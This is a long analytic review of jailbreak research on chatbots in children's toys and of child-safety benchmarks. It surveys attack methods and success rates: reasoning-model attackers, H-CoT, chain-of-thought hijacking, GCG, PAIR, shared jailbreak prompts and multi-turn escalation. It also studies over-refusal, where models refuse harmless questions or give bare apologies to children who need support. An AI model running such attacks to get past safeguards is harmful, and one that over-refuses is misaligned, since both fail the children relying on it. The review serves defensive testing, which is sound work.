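The results for individual targets are more useful than the overall figure because they show how much a toy maker's choice of model could matter. Claude 4 Sonnet gave a top-scoring reply to only two of the 70 requests (2.86%), whichever model attacked it. Llama 3.1 70B did so for 23 requests and o4-mini for 24. GPT-4o, the default model in FoloToy's bear Kumma when PIRG tested the toy, failed on 43 (61.43%), and DeepSeek-V3 failed on 63 (90%).

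Counting individual replies gives much lower rates. Even for cybercrime, the worst of the seven subjects, only 7.89% of replies received the top score, though an attacker needs only one. The conversations seem to have led to these replies, because when Hagendorff and colleagues put the 70 requests directly to the target models, even the most compliant, DeepSeek-V3, gave a top-scoring reply to only three.

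They argue that the attackers' ability to reason was essential. When they used DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, as the attacker on a sample of the requests, only four of 900 replies received the top score. But one comparison can't establish the cause, and Qwen3 235B, a reasoning model, succeeded on only nine of the 70 requests. It often revealed its strategy to the target or confused its role with the target's.

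The attackers were also less independent than the paper's title suggests. The researchers gave them detailed instructions, including suggested ways to persuade, and a brief order to jailbreak the target did not seem to be enough. The attackers mostly used the suggested methods and showed little creativity. People therefore still supplied the expertise in this experiment, once, in the instructions, although Peng and colleagues write that such attacks remove the need for human expertise entirely. The real change from earlier methods is that each further attack then needed only computing time.

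Agent-driven attacks leave a readable conversation. In this one, the attackers used flattery or tried to build rapport in 84.75% of their messages and claimed an educational or research purpose in 68.56%. Messages with heavy technical jargon averaged 532 tokens, or several hundred words, which is much longer than anything a small child would say to a toy bear. A toy maker could block these by limiting message length, but the attacker could then write shorter ones.

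The researchers also added an instruction to every message the targets received, telling them to refuse if anything earlier in the conversation had sought harmful content. When DeepSeek-R1 then attacked with ten of the requests, only five of 900 messages got a top-scoring reply. The researchers did not measure how many harmless questions the targets refused as a result. Such refusals would be the main drawback for a children's product.

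There are few results for newer models. Four attacks succeeded in Owiredu-Ashley's small experiment, two on Claude Opus 4.6 and one each on Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. Four successes are too few to rank the models.

For toys, reasoning-model agents are more useful as testers than as attackers, because nobody is likely to use one just to get unsafe answers from a toy. An agent that plays a stubborn seven-year-old for 60 turns could find failures before a real child does, and the maker could repeat the test every time it changes the system prompt.

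### Interference with a model's reasoning

Reasoning models often use their intermediate steps to check whether a request is safe. Timm and colleagues observe that more reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak, because it has more chances to detect a trick. But if refusals depend on this reasoning, an attacker who can influence it can also influence whether the model refuses.

*H-CoT* (Kuo, Zhang and colleagues, February 2025) demonstrated an attack that bypassed models' safety checks by exploiting the intermediate reasoning that the models displayed to users. The attack presented dangerous requests as teaching material. Refusal rates fell from 98% to below 2%.

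Peng and colleagues present this fall as a result for several models, including OpenAI's o1 and o3, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. But the 98% was the initial refusal rate of o1 alone, and later updates had made that model less safe even without the attack. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking gave harmful answers to the same requests without the attack, so their refusal rates could not fall nearly as far. According to Cyber Security News' *Research Jailbreaked OpenAI o1/o3, DeepSeek-R1, & Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking Models*, the test contained 50 requests in ten categories, so each request counts for two percentage points.

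Those models are now old, but their immediate successors were no better protected against a related method. In *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025) surrounded harmful requests with a large amount of harmless reasoning. On HarmBench, they reported success rates of 99% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 94% for o4-mini, 100% for Grok 3 mini and 94% for Claude 4 Sonnet.

The result for Claude 4 Sonnet is striking because the same model had complied with only two of 70 requests when other AI models tried to persuade it. The two studies' different requests and standards for success may explain some of the gap, but hardly all of it. A model can evidently resist one family of attack very well and have almost no resistance to another, so a single score for "jailbreak robustness" can be badly misleading.

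The newest models appear more resistant, though the evidence is indirect. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted all 1,500 combinations in the July 2026 tests, but those tests relied mainly on stories, false authority, encodings and planted examples, not on interference with reasoning. In *For Research Purpose Only* (2026), most attacks failed against GPT-5.6 Sol, but a new one succeeded 36% to 38% of the time, depending on the judge. Only repeating Kuo's and Zhao's attacks on current models would show whether developers have fixed this weakness or just blocked the published versions.

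These attacks may add long passages for the model to process, and the messages visibly contain far more reasoning than a normal question would. A talking toy speaks only the finished reply, so it gives an attacker no reasoning to copy. An attacker could still study the same model through another product, but would then have to read the resulting passage aloud to the toy, which may stop listening after a few seconds.

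## Attacker access and the disagreements between taxonomies

Someone who can only talk to a toy has far fewer options than someone who has downloaded the model inside it. Researchers call this difference attacker access, meaning what an attacker can see or change, and usually describe it at three levels:

- Black-box access is the conversation alone. The attacker sends messages and reads the replies.
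- Grey-box access adds some extra outputs, such as the probabilities that the model gave to different words.
- White-box access covers the model's internals, including its weights, the numbers that training has set.

Papers define these levels of access differently. Maple and colleagues define a black-box attacker as one who controls only the message and has no access to the system prompt. By that definition, a developer who writes the system prompt has more than black-box access. Mao and colleagues do not use a grey-box level, so they would probably count the same developer as a black-box attacker.

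### Five people on the scale

A six-year-old talking to a chatbot in a plush bear and a fourteen-year-old with a chat account both have black-box access, but the six-year-old has the weakest form of it. The younger child can't see the transcript, correct a misheard word or paste in text. The fourteen-year-old can type exactly what they want, paste in several pages, attach pictures and start again as often as they like.

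*A Domain-Based Taxonomy* divides the text that a chatbot processes into the system prompt, the user's messages and the model's own replies. The child and the teenager control only the user's messages. A developer using the API also writes the system prompt, can send thousands of messages automatically and, with some services, receives word probabilities, which makes the access grey-box. Model companies usually stop developers from writing the opening of a reply for the model to continue. Someone who runs the model on their own computer can write in all three regions.

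The three levels have no obvious place for a toy maker that can alter the model but not see inside it, because they are based on the assumption that people who can change more can also see more. Zhang and colleagues cite research in which ten harmful training examples were enough to jailbreak GPT-3.5 Turbo. OpenAI has never published that model's weights, so the researchers must have changed it through OpenAI's own training service, without seeing inside it.

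The fifth person has downloaded a model whose developer has published its weights. This gives full white-box access, and Zhang and colleagues cite a case in which removing a model's safety training cost less than $200. But the access covers only the person's own copy. If a toy bear in a shop runs on the same model, this person can still only talk to the bear. A level of access is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher says which system it applies to.

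The table applies Peng and colleagues' six families to these five people. The entries are inferences from what each kind of attack requires, not test results, and they assume the toy maker runs the model itself.

| Family | Child with a toy | Teenager with a chat account | Developer using the API | Toy maker who can alter the model | Holder of open weights, on their own copy | Could reach a child as a shared prompt |
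|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-crafted | Yes, by voice | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Optimisation-based | No | Slowly, by hand | Yes, except methods that need the weights | Yes | Yes | Yes, if typed |
| Model-exploiting | No | No | Only through settings or training that the service offers | Yes | Yes | No, but a product could contain an altered model |
| Cross-modal and cross-lingual | In another language | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
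| Agent-driven | No | Slowly, by hand | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only as a fixed script |
| Reasoning-exploiting | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if typed |

The last column contains more than the first because making an attack and using it can require different levels of access. GCG, an optimisation-based method, uses a model's internal calculations to find a string of characters that weakens its refusals when added to a question. This search requires white-box access, but anyone with access to a text box can then enter the string. For example, an older brother could copy one from a website and type it into a six-year-old's tablet.

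### Prompts that other people have shared

Mao and colleagues cite a study of 1,405 jailbreak prompts that identified 131 communities sharing them. Some prompts stayed online for more than 240 days, according to Zhang and colleagues.

Popularity is a poor guide to how well a prompt works, however. *JailbreakRadar* tested the three prompts with the most votes on a sharing website, using nine models that are now old. The most successful prompt got forbidden answers to 62% of the questions on average, and the other two to 43%. When the testers asked the questions without a jailbreak prompt, the models answered 42%. That figure is high partly because the models mostly answered questions on subjects such as political campaigning, even though company policies restricted them.

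The averages also hide large differences between models. The most successful prompt worked on 99% of the questions with GPT-3.5 and on none with Llama 3.1, although Llama answered 39% of them when asked directly. Llama had probably learned to recognise the prompt and refuse any question that came with it. A child who copies a well-known prompt may therefore get fewer forbidden answers than one who asks directly.

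### How the schemes sort attacks

*JailbreakRadar* begins by asking whether an attack changes the wording of the forbidden question. If it doesn't, the attack belongs to the generation-parameter family, which changes only the settings that control how the model picks its words. One of the 17 methods works this way. The other 16 go into five families according to how someone or something produced the new wording:

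- Human-based prompts come from people who posted them online (three methods).
- Obfuscation-based methods encode the question, translate it or replace words with innocent synonyms (four).
- Heuristic-based methods start from a prompt that a person wrote and search for better versions (three).
- Feedback-based methods revise the prompt in response to a score or to the model's internal calculations (four).
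- Fine-tuning-based methods train a separate AI model to write jailbreaks (two).

Peng and colleagues say they follow this framework, but their families match it only loosely. They combine the heuristic and feedback families under optimisation and split obfuscation, putting codes and word substitutions under human-crafted attacks and translation under cross-lingual ones. In *JailbreakRadar*, fine-tuning means that the attacker trains their own model and leaves the target unchanged, whereas Peng and colleagues' model-exploiting family includes training that alters the target.

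Peng and colleagues also describe all six families as generation mechanisms, but only three of them are. "Human-crafted", "optimisation-based" and "agent-driven" describe what produces an attack. "Model-exploiting" describes what the attack changes, "cross-lingual" the language it uses, and "reasoning-exploiting" the weakness it depends on. The families can therefore overlap. For example, a trick question that a person writes in Zulu is both human-crafted and cross-lingual.

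In *Guarding the Guardrails*, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) sort prompts by linguistic mechanism, meaning how the wording gets past the model's limits. Their seven families are impersonation, persuasion, privilege escalation (claiming special authority), cognitive overload, obfuscation, goal conflict and data poisoning. They treat how a prompt was generated as a separate dimension, with three categories for automated methods.

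The researchers tested the scheme on 1,364 conversations in which 48 master's students in Rome attacked an Italian language model. Most conversations needed several labels. The published counts for the seven families and two extra categories add up to 2,457, or 1.8 per conversation. The researchers also did not fully separate how an attack was generated from its mechanism. When an attack relied mainly on text that a program had found earlier, they labelled it "automatic" and gave it none of the seven mechanisms. If the two dimensions had been separate, the attack would have had a label for each.

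*A Domain-Based Taxonomy* sorts attacks by the weakness they use. It starts from competing objectives and mismatched generalisation and adds a lack of robustness. A model lacks robustness when its training included too few examples of some harmful requests, so a small change of wording can get past the refusal. A fourth category holds attacks that combine these weaknesses. Sorting attacks this way could help a toy maker choose a repair, but the toy maker would need to know why an attack worked, and often can only guess. The taxonomy marks black-box and white-box access separately.

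One of Mao and colleagues' two schemes classifies attacks mainly by the attacker's permissions. It separates white-box from black-box attacks, then divides each group by target: a language model, a model that also handles images or sound, or an agent that can take actions. A toy maker could use this scheme to work out who could carry out an attack, but not what the attack would look like in a transcript. The other scheme covers the stage at which an attack happens and what it interferes with.

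Four attacks show how far apart some of these schemes are:

| Attack | *JailbreakRadar* | Peng and colleagues | Giarrusso and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | Feedback-based | Optimisation-based | Refinement by an AI model | Optimisation-based |
| GCG | Feedback-based | Optimisation-based | Feedback-driven optimisation | Optimisation-based |
| Translation into a less common language | Obfuscation-based | Cross-lingual | Obfuscation | Encoding-based |
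| Gradual escalation | Not among the 17 methods | Human-crafted or agent-driven | Data poisoning | Multi-turn |

"Data poisoning" is the most confusing of these labels. It usually means tampering with the data used to train a model, but Giarrusso and colleagues use it for corrupting the conversation. Their definition includes cases where a child drifts from talking about birthday cakes to talking about candles.

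The word "generation" can also mislead. *BELLS-O* (2026), a test of the filters that supervise chatbots, describes its three categories of jailbreak as differing in "generation methodology", but they mostly describe what a prompt looks like. It leaves out prompts that a program or an AI model developed against a particular target, and it classifies strings found by programs as obfuscation. Sorting by appearance suits a test of filters, because a filter checks the prompt and has no record of how it was made.

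### Where PAIR belongs

PAIR uses one AI model to write the messages and another to score the target's replies. It is feedback-based because it uses scores, optimisation-based because it keeps improving the message, and agent-driven because an AI model writes it.

A survey's general claims about a family of attacks may not apply to every method in it. Peng and colleagues place PAIR in the optimisation-based family and describe it as a black-box method, but later write that this family needs white-box or grey-box access and produces text that perplexity filters can detect. They name three other methods in that passage, including GCG, and probably had those in mind. But a toy maker who read only the comparison could conclude that a closed model is safe from the whole family.

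Neither claim holds for PAIR. In *JailbreakRadar*'s tests, a perplexity filter cut GCG's average success rate from 57% to 9%, but PAIR, which writes fluent sentences, still averaged 64%.

*JailbreakRadar* also puts the two methods in one family. It justifies this with a broad definition of feedback, borrowed from control engineering, that covers both a judge's score and calculations inside the model. The definition is consistent, but the methods it groups together respond very differently to the same filter.

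Whether a method started from a seed, a jailbreak that a person had already written, was a better predictor of its success. When the researchers applied eight defences together, success rates fell to zero for all four seed-based methods, which came from two different families. PAIR and a related method, TAP, which don't use seeds, still succeeded 16% and 19% of the time. This is probably because prompts developed from the same few seeds resemble one another, which makes them easy to recognise.

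PAIR is also hard to classify by number of turns, because the attacking model goes through many rounds but normally sends each attempt to the target in a new conversation.

### Other hard cases

The survey by Peng and colleagues classifies Crescendo as a human-crafted attack and Hagendorff and colleagues' attacks by reasoning models as agent-driven, although both work over several turns. Both choices are correct by the survey's criteria. But a toy maker who sorted its test failures this way would split one weakness, a tendency to give in over several turns, between two families.

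Zhang and colleagues avoid that by putting multi-turn attacks in a separate family. But this family includes many-shot jailbreaking, which needs only one turn because the attacker can put its many planted examples into a single message. Many-shot jailbreaking and Crescendo both use earlier replies, real or invented, to make a forbidden reply more likely.

Taxonomies disagree even about the access that GCG needs. Mao and colleagues and *JailbreakRadar* call it white-box, while Giarrusso and colleagues describe the strings it finds as a black-box example. The first label probably refers to finding a string and the second to using it.

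Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries between their families blur, because the most dangerous attacks increasingly combine several of them. That is true, but it doesn't explain why PAIR or Crescendo is hard to classify. PAIR is a single method, and it is hard to place because the families are defined by different criteria.

### Turns, generation and access as separate axes

A researcher could instead record generation mechanism, access and number of turns separately for every attack. Access would need two entries, one for making the attack and one for using it. This is how six attacks would look:

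| Attack | What generates it | Access needed to make it | Access needed to use it | Turns with the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona prompt shared online | A person | Black-box | Black-box | One |
| Escalation by hand | A person | Black-box | Black-box | Several |
| Escalation by a reasoning model | An AI model | Black-box | Black-box | Several |
| PAIR | An AI model guided by scores | Black-box | Black-box | One, after many tries |
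| GCG | A search program | White-box | Black-box | One |
| Changed settings for picking words | Someone who controls the settings | White-box, according to *JailbreakRadar* | The same | One |

With separate records, a tester can change one thing at a time. The two kinds of escalation differ only in whether a person or an AI model generates the messages. If a bear refuses a person's requests for ten turns but complies with an AI model's over ten turns, the length of the conversation can't explain the difference. Comparing Peng and colleagues' human-crafted and agent-driven families would not rule out length, because the human-crafted family also contains single messages.

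The axes are separate but not independent, because some combinations don't exist. GCG, for example, can't do its calculations without a model's internals. Zhang and colleagues' wider scheme sorts attacks by access, how freely the target system can act and how far the harm can spread. They similarly call its levels "partly orthogonal", meaning that several can occur together.

Some recent work already records attacks in roughly this way. *Intent-Oriented Systematization of Multi-Turn LLM Jailbreaks* (2026) groups methods by how they spread a harmful aim over a conversation, then lists each method's mechanism, how much of the interaction it uses and whether it relies on other AI models. Methods in the same group turned out to work in substantially different ways. *PIAtlas* (2026), in a comparison of taxonomies, describes another 2026 scheme that sorts jailbreaks first by number of turns and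 then by technique.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in safety testing, describes jailbreaks along four overlapping "axes": searching for effective strings, manipulating meaning, using several turns, and exploiting a model's ability to use tools. Only the number of turns is a property that every attack has. The other three are kinds of attack, so this is closer to another list of families than a set of axes.

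Calling a test "multi-turn" leaves out details that the survey says should be reported: the maximum number of turns, whether the attacker can see hidden signals from the safety system, whether each trial starts a new conversation, and whether one harmful reply counts as success.

For toys, the number of turns probably deserves the most attention. A child almost always has black-box access and either makes up the messages or copies them from someone else. Conversation length varies far more, from one question to an afternoon of play, so a toy maker with little time should test long conversations before elaborate methods of generating prompts.

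### The case for one simple list

MLCommons' benchmark puts each attack in one category, according to its dominant mechanism, and uses fixed rules to decide which mechanism is dominant. No attack counts twice, so the results for different categories are easy to compare. Two teams that follow the rules should also put the same attack in the same category.

Overlapping labels make results harder to interpret. In the Rome experiment, conversations that used impersonation succeeded 15.1% of the time and those that used goal conflict 11.9%. But many conversations used more than one technique, and a single success could raise the rate of every family it involved, so the figures don't show which technique made the difference. Giving each conversation a single label would simplify the arithmetic but hide when a student had combined two techniques.

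Separate axes also multiply the number of tests. With three levels of access, four ways to generate an attack and either one turn or several, there are 24 combinations. Crossing these with the 11 types of harmful content in the MLCommons benchmark gives 264. Even if many of these are impossible, a benchmark needs many tests of each remaining combination to give a reliable rate. Maple and colleagues used only 12 attacks and left one out of the results because of a problem with the automated judge.

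Their list works well partly because they limited the benchmark to single messages from attackers with black-box access, so two of the three axes don't vary. They also keep the type of harmful content separate from the type of attack. If the benchmark also included long conversations or altered models, the list would have the same problems that Peng and colleagues have with PAIR and Crescendo.

A taxonomy can also help a filter detect jailbreaks. Giarrusso and colleagues gave GPT-5 the user's side of 91 successful jailbreaks and asked whether the user was attempting one. It recognised 65.9% of them without the taxonomy and 78.0% with it. But the test contained no harmless conversations, so the taxonomy may only have made GPT-5 more likely to flag any conversation, which would be a drawback in a product built on pretend play. GPT-5 was much worse at naming the techniques, finding 22% of the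 correct families on average without the taxonomy and 26% with it.

The best taxonomy depends on who is keeping the record. A support worker at a toy company who reads a transcript can count the turns and recognise a pirate story, but usually can't tell whether a child made up the story, copied it or got it from a program. An incident log can therefore probably record only visible features and the turn number reliably, as in "story, turn 34". The company's own testers know how they produced each message and what access they had, so they have no reason to leave those details out.

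## What child-safety benchmarks measure

A toy company can start with a benchmark, a published set of questions or conversations with a rule for scoring the replies, instead of writing every test itself. Since early 2025, researchers have released at least eight benchmarks for children's use of chatbots. These differ in their assumptions about what children ask, their methods of imitating a child and their criteria for a good answer. If a toy bear flatly refuses to discuss candles, for example, that reply could pass one benchmark and lose marks on another.

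### Eight benchmarks side by side

Five of the eight benchmarks send the model a single message and score the reply. Khoo and colleagues designed *MinorBench* around questions to a school chatbot. Jiao, Murali and colleagues (2025) adapted the prompts in *Safe-Child-LLM* from collections built to test models used by adults. For *SproutBench*, Xing, Wei and colleagues (2025) had language models write or adapt more than a thousand prompts. *CAREBench* covers both children who use chatbots and people who use chatbots against children. COAI Research's *ParentEval* gives models age ratings like those on video games.

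The other three benchmarks include simulated conversations, in which a language model plays the child. *Evaluating LLM Safety Across Child Development Stages* (Murali, Afroogh and colleagues, 2025) presents ChildSafe. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (Arif, Borah and Mihalcea, 2026) presents KIDBench, which also has a single-message part. *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety* (Herlin) reports results from KORA, which covers 25 kinds of risk.

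| Benchmark | Ages | Source of prompts | Turns | Models | Judge | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MinorBench | About 12 | 299 written by researchers, partly from pupils' real chats | 1 | 6 | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Refusal rates from 4.3% to 97.0%, depending on model and system prompt |
| Safe-Child-LLM | 7–12, 13–17 | 200, many rewritten from general attack collections | 1 | 8 | People | 71.5% to 95.0% of replies safe |
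| SproutBench | 0–6, 7–12, 13–18 | 1,283 written or adapted by language models | 1 | 47 | Qwen-2.5 | Average scores from 3.26 to 4.61 out of 5 |
| ChildSafe | 6–8, 9–11, 12–14, 15–17 | Simulated children | 5 | 4 | GPT-4o | Scores from 0.70 to 0.78 out of 1 |
| KIDBench | 7–11 | 500 questions and 100 scenarios, based on adults' posts about children | 1 or 5 | 13 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Large gains when the model knows the child's age |
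| CAREBench | Under 18 | 500 written by language models, partly reviewed by specialists | 1 | 7 | Three models together | Failure rates from 2.3% to 58.0% |
| ParentEval | 3–6, 7–12, 13–17, 18+ | 316 ordinary and 62 adversarial | 1 | 12 | DeepSeek V3 | Every model passes until the prompts become adversarial |
| KORA | Children and teenagers | Simulated children | Several | 32 | A language model | Models fail in nearly half of scenarios on average |

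The smallest models did worst in SproutBench, and two small ones came last in Safe-Child-LLM. But larger models did not always score higher. SproutBench's best score went to a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, just ahead of one ten times larger.

SproutBench's figures need some caution. Xing and colleagues give the number of models as 47 in most places but 35 in their conclusion, and their description of how they produced the prompts accounts for only 883 of the 1,283. They also say in one passage that child psychologists did the scoring and in another that Qwen-2.5 did. Qwen-2.5 is more likely, since there were about 60,000 replies to score.

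CAREBench's overall failure rate is a poor guide to what a child would experience. Only four of its 12 categories concern children using a chatbot, and the others mostly concern people trying to manipulate, track or exploit children. GPT-5.4 had the worst overall rate, 58.0%, partly because it complied with prompts in many of those other categories. Claude Fable 5 had the best, 2.3%, but failed 26% of prompts in which a child wanted the chatbot to replace a therapist and 17% of those about emotional dependency. Those two rates are the most relevant for a maker of companion toys.

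### When a refusal counts as a pass

Khoo and colleagues scored only whether a model refused. They asked the same questions under four system prompts. The first described the model as a teaching assistant for children, and the second made it a maths tutor for 12-year-olds. The third added an instruction to answer nothing irrelevant, and the fourth also asked for replies that were safe and suitable for the child's age. The refusal rates, in percent, were:

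| Model | Assistant for children | Maths tutor, age 12 | Plus "nothing irrelevant" | Plus "safe and appropriate" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 4.3 | 56.2 | 97.0 | 89.3 |
| o3-mini | 5.4 | 28.8 | 76.6 | 44.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5.7 | 70.6 | 96.3 | 85.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 29.4 | 65.9 | 87.3 | 66.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.4 | 31.4 | 92.6 | 71.6 |
| DeepSeek R1, small version | 6.4 | 17.1 | 22.4 | 19.1 |

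Khoo and colleagues attribute the rise between the first two columns to the mention of the child's age. But the second system prompt also made the chatbot a maths tutor, which gave it a reason to decline a question about kissing from anyone. A tutor that refused everything except maths would score 100% without recognising any danger to a child. Refusing every other topic may suit a homework app, but not a toy bear, which has no set subject.

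The last column shows that asking for safe replies unexpectedly lowered the refusal rate of all six models, by 32.5 percentage points for o3-mini. The models probably began to answer gently where they had refused before, and the scoring rule counts any substantial answer as a failure. Most parents would presumably want a gentle answer when a child asks whether a friend's insult matters.

Jiao and colleagues tried to avoid this problem with a scale from 0 (a firm refusal with an explanation or safer suggestion) to 5 (active encouragement of harm). Arif and colleagues went further by scoring six qualities separately, including emotional support and whether the reply directs the child to a suitable adult. The table applies the three sets of rules to the candle question. The entries are inferences from the rules, not test results.

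| Reply to an eight-year-old who asks how to light a candle | MinorBench | Safe-Child-LLM | KIDBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bare refusal | Pass | Safe, mild refusal | Loses marks for support and guidance |
| Candles are a job for grown-ups, so ask one | Pass | Safe, strong refusal | High marks |
| A simple explanation of why flames are dangerous, then the same advice | Pass or fail | Safe, strong refusal | Probably the highest marks |
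| Step-by-step instructions | Fail | Harmful, total compliance | Loses marks for safety and limits |

The third reply gives a substantial answer and also refers the user to someone better qualified. MinorBench's rule counts a substantial answer as a failure and such a referral as a refusal, so the benchmark could score the reply either way.

A program that answered every CAREBench prompt with the same one-sentence apology passed 99.9% of the time. The researchers ran this check to see whether the judges were simply reacting to alarming prompts, and the result shows that they weren't. It also means that a chatbot can pass by giving only an apology to a child who confides in it and needs help. *CAREBench* doesn't measure excessive refusals, so its scores are safest to read alongside those from a test that does.

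On KIDBench, Arif and colleagues found that 83.8% of replies about self-harm were refusals without adequate guidance when nothing indicated that the user was a child. Referring a child to an adult can also be wrong. Of 65 replies to questions where a parent or relative might be causing the harm, 24.6% recommended a parent or family member without qualification, and only 30.8% clearly suggested an adult who was not involved.

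### What changes when the model knows the user's age

Arif and colleagues asked each of KIDBench's 500 questions in three ways. The first version contained no sign of a child, and the second added an implicit cue, such as a mention of a school friend. The third repeated the first, but the system prompt stated that the user was aged 7 to 11. Implicit cues raised scores by 8.6% to 46.8%, depending on the model, and an explicit age raised them by a further 9.9% to 30.4%. The average gains were 0.89 points and then another 0.78 on KIDBench's scale from 1 to 5.

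The low scores without cues are not quite failures, because a model that answers an unknown user as it would an adult is doing what most users want. The judge marks it down for not using information it was never given. The gains with cues are more useful, because they show that the models could already adapt and lacked only information about the user. Herlin found the same with KORA, where all 32 models improved when given the child's age, by 26 points on average.

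MinorBench's results appear to contradict this. Five of its six models refused fewer than one question in ten even when told that they were assisting children. The models were older, but the difference is probably mainly due to the scoring. A model told that it is talking to a child may simplify its answer, add a warning and mention a parent. KIDBench rewards all of these changes, while MinorBench rewards a model only for refusing or referring the child elsewhere.

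Implicit cues also had less effect on the most serious problems. The share of KIDBench replies that enabled or inappropriately escalated a risky situation fell only from 13.5% to 10.2%. Factual errors rose from 3.4% to 7.6%, possibly because simplifying an explanation makes it easier to get wrong.

A toy maker knows roughly how old its users will be and can put the age in the system prompt, but a general chatbot has to estimate it. *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (2026), an audit of age checks, reports that chatbots estimated users' ages correctly 93% to 99% of the time from explicit cues but only 19% to 42% of the time from implicit ones. It also reports that none of the chatbots blocked users they had identified as children.

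A company can also use information from outside the conversation. According to Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens*, OpenAI's age prediction considers how long the account has existed, the times of day it is active and patterns of use, as well as the topics discussed and the age the user gives. A new account on a family tablet would offer few of these clues.

### Adversarial prompts and deliberate escalation

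ParentEval separates ordinary prompts from attempts to get around a model's limits. On the 316 ordinary prompts, all 12 models earned the rating for ages three and up. In the 62 adversarial prompts, the simulated user might claim to be older, cite a teacher's permission, plead for affection or make a dangerous request sound innocent. On these, four models dropped to a rating of seven and up: GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 72B, Ministral 8B and Ministral 3B. On emotional safety alone, Ministral 3B fell to 13 and up, the worst result on any single measure.

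Each reply received four scores, for content, emotional safety, suitability for the child's stage of development and adjustment to the child's age. COAI Research reports that the average number of high-risk scores per reply rose from 0.10 to 0.68. With four scores per reply, that is a rise from about 2.5% to 17% of all scores.

The models rarely produced violent or sexual content, even in response to adversarial prompts. More often they agreed with children's harsh views of themselves, encouraged emotional attachment or gave information at an adult level. False claims of age or authority, the user-role framing described earlier, worked best. The youngest group, aged three to six, accounted for 37% of the prompts but 54.5% of the adversarial failures.

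The adversarial prompts contained different and possibly harder questions, so the sevenfold rise does not measure the effect of pressure alone. A fairer test would ask each question plainly and then with the child's pretext. With only 62 adversarial prompts across four age groups, a few unusual ones could also change any group's result.

Four other benchmarks are less useful for testing deliberate escalation, because each conversation contains only one message:

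- MinorBench mostly asks plain questions that a child might ask without meaning any harm.
- Safe-Child-LLM mixes accidental misuse with purposeful attempts to break rules.
- SproutBench includes categories for testing a model's tolerance, getting around restricted topics and emotional manipulation.
- CAREBench includes stories, personas and false professional authority.

ChildSafe has five-turn conversations and a category for boundary testing, but Murali and colleagues deliberately simulate naive children, not manipulative ones. KIDBench comes closer to adversarial prompting with a scenario in which a child's innocent follow-up questions gradually push the chatbot towards an explanation unsuitable for the child's age. The researchers planned this boundary walking, although the simulated child does it by accident. Arif and colleagues leave deliberate attacks by children, and by adults posing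 as children, to future work.

Rath and colleagues come closest to testing deliberate escalation by a child, because their simulated children steered each conversation towards a harmful subject. But their conversations also ended after at most five turns, and no benchmark here would detect a toy that starts to fail at turn 30. apgard, which has built a youth mental-health benchmark on top of KORA, plans to release another by the end of 2026 that measures how models handle warning signs over time.

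### Where the questions come from

MinorBench is arguably the most realistic, because Khoo and colleagues adapted some of its questions from the Singapore pupils' logs. KIDBench's questions began as online posts in which parents, teachers and childcare workers described what children had asked, and the researchers rewrote them. Adults are more likely to post a funny or alarming question than a dull one, so KIDBench probably overstates how often children ask awkward questions.

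Safe-Child-LLM's categories reflect its origins. One of its prompts for younger children is about making disinformation campaigns cheaper, which few nine-year-olds would want to do. Jiao and colleagues left explicit sexual content out of the prompts for the younger group because they considered it unrealistic, but the Singapore pupils, some of whom may have been that young, asked about it.

For part of SproutBench, Xing and colleagues used GPT-4 to adapt Safe-Child-LLM's prompts for different ages, so parts of the two benchmarks derive from the same adult prompts. Agreement between them is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent tests. Adaptation can also remove the risk a prompt was meant to test. In one published example, a request for a prank became a request for a silly joke to play at school, which a chatbot should probably answer.

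A clinical psychologist reviewed artificial prompts for CAREBench and rated 73% of them as very realistic and 88% as describing very plausible situations. The researchers revised those that fell short. This review helps show that a child could say such things, but it does not measure how often children do.

### Simulated children

Murali and colleagues simulated the youngest children by making a language model's word choices more random, limiting its replies to 150 tokens and restricting its vocabulary. They gave the oldest group more predictable wording and longer replies. They then compared the results with CHILDES, a database of transcripts of real children's speech, and found no statistically significant difference in sentence length, variety of words or grammatical complexity.

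A simulated child can match all three and still behave unlike a child. In the published samples, some simulated children seem to take the chatbot's role instead of the child's. For example, a simulated teenager who is asked for help with fractions complains that there are more pressing concerns, then agrees to help. If this happened often, ChildSafe partly measured how chatbots respond to other chatbots that have confused the two roles.

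Murali and colleagues argue that any model that fails this test is unsafe, and that a model that passes might still be unsafe. They do not claim that their agents replicate children. They are right that passing doesn't show a model is safe, but failing shows it is unsafe only if the failures come from something real children do, and not from oddities of the simulation.

The paper's main finding is that scores were lowest for the youngest group, at 0.715 compared with 0.797 for ages nine to 11. The paper reports this as a drop of 11.5%, but it is closer to 10.3% of the higher score. The comparison also rests on few conversations. Each model had 75 across four age groups and five kinds of scenario, an average of fewer than four per combination.

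For KIDBench, three people read 100 of the simulated child's questions and rated 70% as clearly childlike, 26% as having minor problems and 4% as unlike a child's. These ratings are more direct evidence than sentence length, but the raters judged what a child would plausibly type without comparing the questions with real conversations.

Reply quality often declined over KIDBench's five turns, by up to 0.959 points on the five-point scale. That figure exaggerates the decline because it compares the first reply with the worst of the next four. Even if quality only fluctuated at random, the worst of four replies would usually be worse than the first, by about one standard deviation on average. The researchers' straight-line fit through all five scores avoids this problem and still shows an overall decline. Stating the child's age raised the scores but did not significantly slow the decline.

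The replies got worse mostly because the models gave more generic refusals and less emotional support, rather than more harmful content. This is almost the opposite of what Salmani and Lewis found, but their simulated users were pursuing forbidden information and KIDBench's mostly were not. A toy's replies can therefore become either more harmful or less supportive over a conversation, and an attack success rate detects only the increase in harmful content.

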